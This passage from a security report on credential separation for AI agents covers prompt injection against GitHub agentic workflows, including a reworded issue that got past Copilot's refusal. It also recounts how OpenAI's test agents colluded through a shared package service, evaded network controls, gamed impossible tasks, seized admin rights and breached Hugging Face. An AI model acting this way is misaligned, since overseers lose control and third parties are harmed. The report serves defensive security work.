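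*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much such restrictions help. It ran eleven kinds of attack on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories, using actions based on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. At least one serious attack worked against each provider. Some attacks relied on the job's token, which the standard GitHub Actions step for copying a repository into a job leaves in a file there. A one-line setting prevents this. In one set of tests, it reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to six, and the agent could still do all five ordinary reviews used for comparison. Restricting the agent's tools instead reduced the number to five but broke one of the reviews.

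The same study compared its results with those from three simulators that other researchers use to test agents. The best simulator classified 71% of the attacks that worked on GitHub as harmless, partly because its simulated machine had no leftover token to steal. This is a reason to test credential separation on the real platform.

Newer models resisted some of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 didn't follow hostile instructions planted in the configuration files that an agent loads at the start, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Each test ran only five times, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still succeed up to 43% of the time. That evidence is too weak to justify leaving a key within a model's reach.

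These weaknesses are common enough that automated scanning finds hundreds of them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI agents and confirmed 496 exploitable vulnerabilities, 343 of them previously unknown.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work

In February 2026, GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which is designed to keep credentials away from the model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one trust domain, with secrets in environment variables and files visible to every process on the machine. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. It is concerned about prompt injection, but it also warns that agents have a "surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for completing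 their tasks.

To create a GitHub Agentic Workflow, a developer writes a text file with configuration at the top, followed by plain-language instructions for the agent. The configuration sets when the workflow runs, which tools the agent has and what it may change. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) found 4,533 such workflows across 1,528 repositories.

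According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, one job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has a suitable role. Another cleans the text of the issue or comment, for instance by removing links to untrusted sites. The agent's job starts only after both have finished, and it has read-only permissions.

The agent runs in a *container*, a sandbox that isolates it from other programs on the same machine. A firewall in a separate container allows connections only to listed internet domains. The agent calls its model through an API proxy that holds the model provider's key. It reaches its other tools through a gateway that holds their credentials, including any GitHub access token they need. The proxy and the gateway are both credential brokers, services that use a key on a program's behalf without revealing the key to it.

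To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that records the proposal in a buffer, and nothing changes on GitHub yet. Once the agent has finished, ordinary software checks each proposal. It rejects any kind of change that the developer hasn't allowed and limits the number of each kind. It also removes secrets and unwanted links from the text.

A separate detection job then uses an AI model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. The job uses the same AI engine as the agent but has different instructions and no write access. If it finds a threat, the workflow stops. Otherwise, another job applies the proposal with only the write permission needed for that kind of change.

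| Credential | Where it sits | What the agent can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | API proxy | Call the model |
| Tool credentials, including any GitHub access token | Tool gateway and the tools' own containers | Use the tools that the developer has allowed |
| Token with write access | Jobs that run after the agent has finished | Propose permitted kinds of change |

The agent can use the first two credentials while it runs but can't copy them, as with the private key in OpenSSH. This arrangement doesn't restrict which programs in the container can make requests. GitHub cautions that the API proxy doesn't block other code running there, so a hostile program that the agent installed could also call the model at the owner's expense.

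GitHub also made a compromise on file access. Coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine, and reinstalling them in the container would require allowing more network traffic. GitHub therefore gives the agent a read-only view of the host's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This protects a secret only if it is in one of the covered folders.

The agent's job also restores a cache when it starts and saves one when it ends, before the detection job runs. A job with read-only permission on the repository can still use the cache to leave files for later jobs, so Khan's advice to Cline to keep caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials applies here too.

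### What the final check can judge

Khelifi and colleagues reproduce a short workflow from the kubestellar/console project that shows how the design splits the rules between software and the model. When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent is supposed to add two specific labels if the issue already has a third. The configuration allows at most three labels per run, but the label names and the condition for adding them appear only in the agent's instructions. The final job can therefore reject a fourth label but can't check whether the issue met the condition for adding any.

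The configuration also lists write permission for issues, which the compiler's default strict mode should reject. If the agent's job really had that permission, the agent could have changed issues without using the buffer.

A comment that an agent is permitted to post can do much more harm than a wrong label. In July 2026, Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, published a flaw it called GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow Noma tested started when someone assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's public and private repositories and post a comment in reply. A hostile issue in a public repository led the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post its contents in a public comment.

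The comment's type and destination were both permitted. The secrets filter looks for exact copies of known credentials, so it would not have blocked a confidential document that contained none. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detection job runs automatically for workflows that propose changes in this way. It is unclear whether the job ran in Noma's test or what result it returned.

The only refusal Noma reported came from the model. Copilot declined the hostile request when it stood alone, but complied after Noma changed the wording slightly, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The article attributes the leak to the workflow's excessive permissions as well as the weak guardrail, which seems right. Noma set up the workflow in its own repositories, so the test shows what the product permits but not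 how many companies configure it this way.

If the workflow's credentials had covered only the public repository, GitHub's servers would have denied it access to the private file, however the attacker worded the issue. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), therefore overstates the case in arguing that the private repository "was never a security boundary".

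GitHub treated the problem as a configuration issue. In early July, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub hadn't yet documented the flaw. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable arrangement but had issued no security advisory. A warning helps developers who read it but doesn't stop anyone from combining access to private repositories with permission to post in public. The compiler already rejects some risky configurations and could perhaps reject this one too, although some teams may have a legitimate use for it.

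GitHub also limits what the agent reads, which GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents as the counterpart to the limits on output. The tool gateway hides content whose author or review history doesn't meet a chosen standard. In public repositories, the default admits only material from owners, members and collaborators, which should exclude a stranger's issue. But a workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write, so its developer must relax the filter. It is then safest to give the agent no access to anything private.

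Pull requests are even harder to check, because a harmful change to code can look like an ordinary one. In one test, Isbarov and colleagues let an AI reviewer comment on code but not merge it. All nine attacks still achieved their immediate aim, and in four of them the reviewer failed to report a flaw that the attacker had planted. The reviewer could not merge the code itself, but a maintainer who trusted its review might still do so. Similarly, GitHub's final job can confirm that the agent opened only one pull request and that it went to the right repository, but not that the code is safe. The detection job examines the code, but it may miss the same things as the agent because both run on the same engine.

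Permitted outputs can also connect workflows that share no credentials. Khelifi and colleagues describe three used by the .NET project, Microsoft's open-source programming platform. The first looks for failed tests every 12 hours and files issues about them. The second reads those issues and submits attempted fixes as draft pull requests. The third reviews the work of both each day and proposes changes to their instructions. An error by the first can therefore mislead the second, and a bad proposal from the third could change how both behave. People review the proposed instructions before they take effect, so they may catch a harmful change that the automated limits would allow.

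## A package service shared by OpenAI's isolated test agents

Unlike the .NET workflows, which pass work to each other on purpose, OpenAI's test agents were meant to have no contact. In May 2026 they began leaving each other messages in the service that supplied their software packages. By July they were using that service to reach the internet, where they broke into another company, Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. No human directed these actions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and no outsider misled the models into misbehaving.

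OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI. They didn't check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the events of May and the takeover of the cluster.

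### Separate containers, one package service

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container, where the agent could run code, and controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a controlled service called WebCache.

Agents that write code often need to install packages. OpenAI didn't want the agents' containers to contact public registries directly, so it ran its own copy of JFrog's package manager, Artifactory. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory could download it from a public registry, keep a copy and pass it on. This arrangement is sensible because only one program has to contact the registries, but it gave Artifactory internet access that the agents didn't have.

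OpenAI designed many of the workloads to share one Artifactory credential. It doesn't say which file or variable held the credential, but each agent could use it from inside its own run.

Because OpenAI's agents shared this credential, Artifactory couldn't tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request. OpenAI also couldn't revoke the credential for one agent without cutting off all the others that used it. Sharing it may have looked harmless because the agents all needed the same thing from Artifactory, so none of them gained a permission that OpenAI had meant only for another. In the example of the software company, by contrast, a shared environment file gave the reader the publisher's access.

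### Messages sent with a valid login

The first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but its attempt left a file there.

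On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was also out of reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. The credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them leave files, so agents in runs that OpenAI had separated could exchange messages without exploiting any flaw.

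By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but this didn't lead to a wider response.

### From package user to administrator

The agents that caused the most trouble were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On 26 June, some of them exploited a flaw in an old Artifactory feature for renewing tokens, which let them use the ordinary shared credential to obtain a valid token with full administrator rights.

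The agents used this token to create administrator accounts and install plugins that ran their code inside Artifactory. The accounts were a separate problem because an account can keep working after the run that created it ends, and fixing the original flaw doesn't remove it.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down. While investigating the outage, responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins. They took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials.

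OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with a rebuilt Artifactory, and a new message board soon appeared. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. Most of those that did were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller number ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts because there were over a thousand, many of them millions of tokens long. METR warns that this analysis probably contains errors it didn't catch.

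Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

### Three faults in the arrangement

The shared credential is the most obvious fault. Separate credentials would have let OpenAI trace each message to a run and cut off only that run, but 1,200 agents could still have left each other messages as long as they could all write to a place the others could read.

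The second fault was the shared package service, Artifactory, which METR points out isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. Even before the agents started posting in July, they could see which packages other agents were fetching. On one of the smaller boards, agents requested web pages with made-up names, and Artifactory saved the names in its cache, where others could read them. Reading through a cache changes it, so giving every agent "read-only" access wouldn't necessarily have closed the channel. OpenAI would have needed to give each run its own cache, or to fill a shared one in advance and prevent the agents' requests from changing it.

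Agents can use such a store to plant code as well as to send messages. From 9 July, an agent got Artifactory to save a substitute under the name of a trusted container image, a packaged program that OpenAI's tests might later load. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded the substitute. If one had, it would have run the agent's code, much as Cline's nightly job could have run altered files from its build cache.

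Artifactory also had more network access than the agents it served, which made it a possible confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An agent that controlled where Artifactory sent its requests gained Artifactory's access to the internet. In the effective-authority formula, the agents' grants did not include internet access, but an unchecked deputy added it back. This fault would remain even if Artifactory had only one user. A firewall outside Artifactory could have limited it to a few package registries, regardless of what requests an agent made it send.

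### What the July repairs changed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed route to administrator rights and restricted the types of request agents could make. It also started a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the old messages.

At first the new restrictions seemed to work. On 6 July, Artifactory rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through Artifactory. That afternoon, an agent discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache. About seven hours later, the agent used a folder's name to ask other agents for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

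The agent didn't need a credential to create these folders. OpenAI had removed the shared login, but Artifactory still accepted some requests without a login. Anonymous callers are as hard to tell apart as callers with the same login, and there is no credential to revoke if one of them misbehaves.

| Repair | Shared identity | Shared writable service | Extra network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared credential, 5–6 July | Ended the common login, but some anonymous requests still worked | No change | No change |
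| Blocking the flawed token feature, 5–6 July | Closed the known route from the common login to administrator rights | No change | No change |
| Restricting types of request, 5–6 July | No change | Agents could still create folders | Agents got around it by 8 July |
| Starting a fresh copy, 6 July | No change | Erased old messages but didn't prevent new ones | No change |
| Removing Artifactory from the environment, from 20 July | Removed | Removed | Removed |

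The early repairs mostly addressed the stolen administrator role and the route to it, which responders had found while investigating the outage. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance. If they had, they might have asked whether agents could still write anything that other agents could read.

### Checks that worked and were bypassed

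On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it even though it controlled its whole machine. But the controls left open an indirect route through Artifactory, which the agent then used to reach the internet.

Attempts to become an administrator of the rebuilt Artifactory also failed at first. On 13 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw to run code inside Artifactory and copied the key it used to sign tokens. They could then write their own administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted as genuine. OpenSSH guards against this kind of theft with a separate monitor process, whereas at OpenAI, code running inside the program that served the agents could read the signing key.

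The stolen key remained usable after the run that took it ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found the key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read, along with code an earlier run had left for using it. They used both to regain administrator access.

The same day, agents broke out of one of Artifactory's containers and took over the machine running it. They then gained administrator rights over a *Kubernetes* cluster, a group of machines that run containers under common management. They used credentials they found there to open OpenAI's cloud secret store and read 956 secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

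The store released these secrets because the agents had taken over infrastructure whose credentials the store accepted. OpenAI had restricted what an agent could do from its sandbox, but an agent that took over a supporting service also gained access to whatever that service could reach.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Early on 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

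OpenAI quotes agents that read about the attack on Hugging Face, called it unethical and declined to take part. Others objected but then gave in. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems looked unauthorised, but it continued when another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation. The other agent had no authority to approve anything, and no software checked whether it did. METR says that agents may have taken such messages for instructions, so the board could mislead agents that might not have misbehaved alone. The messages resembled prompt injections, except that they came from other agents in the same set of tests.

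The board also let agents build on each other's work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents became more capable by using exploits others had shared. It says there is no known evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. OpenAI's account differs slightly in mentioning agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. In either case, one agent's refusal did little to limit the rest, which had the same access and could read the same instructions.

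### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which usually separate programs more strongly than containers do. It also controls network access independently at the sandbox and at the cluster. It initially blocked all outgoing connections from these workloads. It also blocked access to Artifactory, then removed the service from the environment.

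The virtual machines make it harder for an agent to take over the computer that runs its sandbox, but they wouldn't have prevented the messages in May. Those agents stayed inside their containers and used a service they had permission to use. A second network layer helps only if it also limits what supporting services can reach. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since its new rules bar high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another system.

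Removing Artifactory dealt with all three faults, but agents will presumably still need packages. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services. It allows high-risk workloads to use a cached internet service for specific jobs. This is safer than live browsing if the agents can't make the service fetch new pages or add anything to the cache. In May, agents in another workload used WebCache, a service intended for browsing, to create a repository on Hugging Face with tokens they had found online. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new cached service hides each run's activity from the others.

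OpenAI also tested how the software and instructions around a model affect how readily it compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, compared with the shorter, more general instructions it gives research models in tests. The report names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

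A hundredfold reduction in how often models choose to break in doesn't limit what an agent can reach when it does. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running, and one that found a working method could post it for the others, so even a rare failure could have spread. Better instructions are useful, but they can't replace a limit on which services an agent can use.

OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had run ExploitGym without the *classifiers*, or automatic filters, that block high-risk hacking in its products, because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. These filters would have flagged the dangerous work, including the hacking that the test was supposed to measure. They also seem unlikely to have stopped the board from forming, because it began with a request for a protein database, which a hacking filter would probably not block.

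OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An alert might not have been enough, since the on-call staff had let the run continue in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an experiment after any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

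### Separate runs meet on GitHub

Agents can also share credentials without an internal service like Artifactory. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), virtual machines isolated the agents from its other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters.

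Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used the accounts. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left where anyone could read it.

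The operator at OpenAI had issued the shared credential and could have issued separate ones. AISI could not, because the accounts were not part of its test setup. GitHub was the shared writable service, and it accepted the bearer token from a second agent too, so that agent could act under an identity that belonged to another run.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the agents ran without any network sandboxing. Both descriptions are fair, because the virtual machines protected AISI's internal systems but did not separate the runs once agents could interact on a public website.

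What agents could do outside the simulated networks depended on the models' compliance. The task instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits. OpenAI points out that the instructions didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the change. AISI's security team later noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour.

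In a third case, the testing company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The fictional target of one exercise had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI notes that the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor used an unknown flaw. Irregular had intended to isolate the tests, but no working control enforced the isolation.

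AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, like those it already uses in its other tests. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. If agents still need GitHub to download tools, the network controls will have to distinguish downloading from posting. Otherwise, separate runs could keep leaving accounts and tokens there for each other.

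## Secrets in a worker's environment: the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. When someone uploads a dataset, programs called *workers* open its files so that visitors can preview the first rows without downloading everything. The workers are ordinary software with no model inside, and they are the first stage of a data-processing pipeline. They held production credentials while opening files from strangers.

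Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a first account on 16 July, before the company knew which model was behind the intrusion. Its much longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through the second account one credential at a time. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, so its summary is more useful than its product recommendations. OpenAI's August report covers the same days from the agents' side. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two companies' accounts aren't wholly independent.

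### What the first worker gave away

The agents were looking for answers to their hacking test and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. OpenAI reports that on 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the tokens allowed uploads and posted them on the agents' message board. Leaks like this are common. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of the site's public datasets.

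Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in file handling. The worker that processed it returned some of its own files, including its environment variables. The agent had not yet run any code on Hugging Face's machines, but it now had keys to cloud services and a database password with no expiry date.

The worker was a confused deputy, reading its own files on behalf of an uploader who had no right to them. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses had blocked earlier attempts to make the worker fetch material from elsewhere, including from the service that provides the machine's cloud identity. But the list applied only to network requests, not to reads from the worker's own disk.

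### Why one flaw exposes every variable

Environment variables are popular because they let a developer run the same program in testing and in production with different passwords, without writing either into the code. Nearly every programming language can also read them in a single line, and the program doesn't have to contact another service or prove its identity to get them.

All code in a program can read its environment variables, so a flaw that lets an attacker run code there exposes every secret stored in them. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files can be just as bad, because Linux also presents a program's environment as a file. Delinea adds that secrets can leak through crash reports and log messages, and that environment variables have no built-in access control, audit trail, expiry or revocation.

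Delinea suggests measuring the damage from any such flaw by the credentials the program holds. In the effective-authority formula, the worker's grants $G$ may have been modest, since it only had to prepare datasets for display, but the credentials it could read, $C$, gave access to much more than that job required.

### From one worker to the clusters

A second flaw let agents run commands on a worker, which was in a container on a machine in a Kubernetes cluster. The worker could reach two more credentials. One was a token for contacting the cluster, which Kubernetes gives to each container by default. The other was the machine's cloud identity, which had more rights than the worker. The worker could request that identity from the local identity service, even though Hugging Face hadn't put it in the worker's environment.

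With the machine's identity, the agents could contact the cluster as that machine. They then obtained tokens, valid for 24 hours, for a storage program whose role allowed it to start containers anywhere in the cluster. On the evening of 11 July, the agents used this new access to read the cluster's *secret objects*, the records in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. One of them held 136 keys, and Hugging Face writes that "everything that follows" in the intrusion descends from it.

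| Credential | Where it sat | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database password without expiry | The worker's environment | An internal database used by the dataset service |
| Machine's cloud identity | A local service that the worker could contact | The cluster, with the machine's rights |
| VPN key | The object with 136 keys | The company's private network |
| Connector credential | The object with 136 keys | A list of about 54 clusters, with administrator rights on those that accepted it |
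| Source-code key | A production secret object | Private code repositories |
| Token-signing key | Among the secrets the agents collected | New identity tokens that Hugging Face's services accepted as genuine |

The *connector*, an internal program, managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given it one credential for all of them and tied that credential to the administrators' group. In the company's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". Unlike OpenAI's shared Artifactory login, this credential had administrator rights from the start.

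The accounts differ on how much access the agents gained. Delinea, following Hugging Face, says they had administrator rights on two clusters within one second and reached most of the others that accepted the credential. OpenAI confirms administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. Delinea may be counting every cluster the agents could have controlled, and OpenAI only those where it has evidence of what they did.

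Hugging Face restricted access to its source-code repositories by network, so the agents needed both the VPN key to join the private network and the source-code key to open the repositories. But both keys were in the cluster's secret objects, where an intruder who could read one could probably read the other. The agents registered devices on the network 181 times over the campaign and downloaded four private repositories.

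Agents ran code on 41 workers. OpenAI says they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. It dates their first command to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, but Delinea reports that they read a worker's cluster token at 10:10 that day. Either the starting point is uncertain or the two timelines use different clocks.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, dates 7,677 of them to 11 July alone. Delinea calculates that only 271 belonged to the phases that reached the company's internal systems. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder could have used the same credentials. Hugging Face concludes, in a passage Willison quotes, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because an agent can make thousands of failed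 attempts to find a few that work.

### What held, and why

Some refusals clearly came from permissions. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took over a worker and obtained its machine credential. The agent could read the records for that machine and the worker's container, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. Other agents obtained the secrets through identities with more rights, so the limits on this credential did not protect the cluster as a whole.

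Hugging Face's controls also denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* compares these denials with the agents' successful read of the object containing 136 keys. The number of denials is a poor measure of how well the controls worked, because the agents gained more from that one read than the denials kept from them.

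In the cloud account, the policy attached to the machine's identity denied every attempt to change anything. The agents had sent the destructive requests in a trial mode, which tests whether a request would succeed without carrying it out, so they weren't trying to destroy anything at that point. The policy would have stopped them if they had been.

The agents couldn't reach the company's main production database. It accepted connections only through a private link and from approved addresses, and their two attempts timed out. This protection didn't depend on keeping the password secret, which matters when an intruder is collecting dozens of passwords.

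The agents used the password from the worker's environment to get into the smaller internal database. Hugging Face found no writes from the compromised machines in the database's audit log for the whole period, and no bulk copying in its network logs. Delinea describes what the agents gained as read access, which could mean that the password allowed only reading or that the agents did nothing else with it. They were searching for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter the records, so lack of interest alone may explain why they wrote nothing.

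Permissions didn't prevent the agents from changing source code. On 13 July, an agent modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request. OpenAI doesn't say whether a Hugging Face employee or an agent cleaning up closed the request and deleted the branch. The change never reached production, but neither company reports a blocked merge. Delinea credits *execution policies* with blocking an attack on Hugging Face's automated build system. But the draft pull request started an automated workflow that ran enough of the agent's code to send a signal over the network, so the policies must have stopped something after that or on a different route.

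On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It also said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that run on the site. In both cases it reported the result of an inspection and didn't name a control that had kept the agents out. The second statement needs a qualification, because the agents were able to write to some public parts of the site. OpenAI later reported that they had repurposed a public dataset repository to hold private data they had taken. Hugging Face may have found no harmful models or packages because planting them wouldn't have helped the agents pass their test.

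The data the agents took also reflects their narrow aim. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets, all apparently connected with benchmark problems and solutions. Delinea says the agents used their forged identity tokens only to read private datasets of their own. OpenAI's later report describes a more serious case, in which an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a 731-megabyte private benchmark file from a user's account.

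Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation from September, found that agents ignored clear warnings from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive. The agents also searched the company's internal Slack messages.

Hugging Face staff ended the intrusion, but later than they could have. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models, had connected the separate signals into a recognisable attack. However, it was a weekend, and the software did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team. When staff responded, they identified the dataset workers as the way in and cut off access. Until then, only the existing permissions and network rules limited the agents.

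### The repairs

Hugging Face closed both flaws in dataset processing and rebuilt the machines the agents had compromised. It also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. It blocked containers from requesting the machine's cloud identity, which Delinea considers the most valuable single repair. That seems right for this intrusion, because the agents used the machine's identity to get from one worker to the rest of the cluster. Hugging Face also tightened its rules on which containers a cluster will start, and shut down the connector to rebuild it.

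Other repairs deal with the credentials themselves. Hugging Face is extending *workload identity*, under which a program proves what it is and where it runs, then receives temporary access, so it needs no stored key. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, says that workload identity, network logs and safer default settings in its product could each have reduced the risk from the stolen VPN key. Hugging Face is also tightening its checks on where requests come from. During the intrusion, agents used credentials issued to one of its machines to send requests from the addresses of two outside hosting companies, and the receiving services didn't reject the requests for coming from outside.

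### What short-lived credentials would have changed

The agents first read a worker's environment at 04:38 on 11 July and logged in to the internal database at 19:59. A password that expired after an hour would have made the morning's copy useless by then, but it might not have prevented the login, because six minutes earlier the agents had gained full control of a worker's machine, where they could have read the current password. Their control program on the workers collected new instructions every five seconds. An agent with this access can copy each replacement credential soon after it arrives.

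Several of the stolen credentials were already temporary. The machine's cloud credentials expired automatically, but the agents still had time to use them from elsewhere. The storage program's tokens lasted 24 hours, nearly twice as long as the agents needed to spread from one worker to several clusters. Delinea recommends cloud credentials that last 15 minutes. These would be much less useful to an intruder who had to use them from another machine, particularly if the receiving service also checked where each request came from. They would do little to stop an intruder who kept working inside the worker.

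Separate credentials for each worker would make requests traceable and let Hugging Face cut off one worker at a time, as they would have for OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could also limit each credential to the dataset the worker was processing, so that a stranger's file would expose little beyond the stranger's own data. The safest arrangement is for the program that opens the file to hold no secrets and pass its results to another program that has the database password. OpenSSH divides its work this way, and with the same division at Hugging Face, the first flaw would have exposed far less.

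Neither change would have fixed the connector. The problem was that a single identity had administrator rights on so many clusters. The agents used the connector to take control of two clusters in one second, so a credential that expired in minutes would have worked just as well for them. Expiry also doesn't help once an intruder has the signing key, because the intruder can make a new token whenever an old one expires. Delinea recommends putting signing in a separate service that programs call, so that no worker can read the key.

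The clearest benefit of short-lived credentials would have come after the intrusion. Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents never entered, because long-lived keys shared between systems made it hard to prove what was still safe. Short-lived credentials would have made much of that work unnecessary. The agents had also left copies of Hugging Face's keys on public web links, where Swarm traces found them more than two months later. The keys no longer worked because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

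## Orchestrators that act for every agent: studies of multi-agent frameworks

Hugging Face's connector had administrator rights on many clusters because its job was to manage them all. An orchestrator is often in a similar position, since it can call on anything the agents it directs can do. Developers can build an orchestrator with a *framework*, a software library that supplies the agent loop, the messaging between agents and the code that runs their tools.

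The widely used frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph each route work differently. In LangGraph, the developer connects agents and tools in a graph that determines what can run next. CrewAI imitates a team of employees. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer gives each agent a role, a goal, a backstory and a set of tools. Tasks then run in a fixed order, or a manager agent assigns them. AutoGen runs a group conversation in which agents take turns in a set order or a model picks which agent goes next. One of its orchestrators, Magentic-One, keeps a ledger of the task to check the group's progress.

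### Where a framework decides access

If a developer wants only the publisher to publish, there are four places to set that rule.

| Where access is decided | Example | If the model asks for something outside its job |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | A CrewAI role or backstory | Only the model's compliance prevents it |
| The agent's tool list | The tools a developer attaches to one agent | The framework runs any tool on the list and no others |
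| The framework's process | A check that runs before each tool call | The check can refuse, if the developer has added one |
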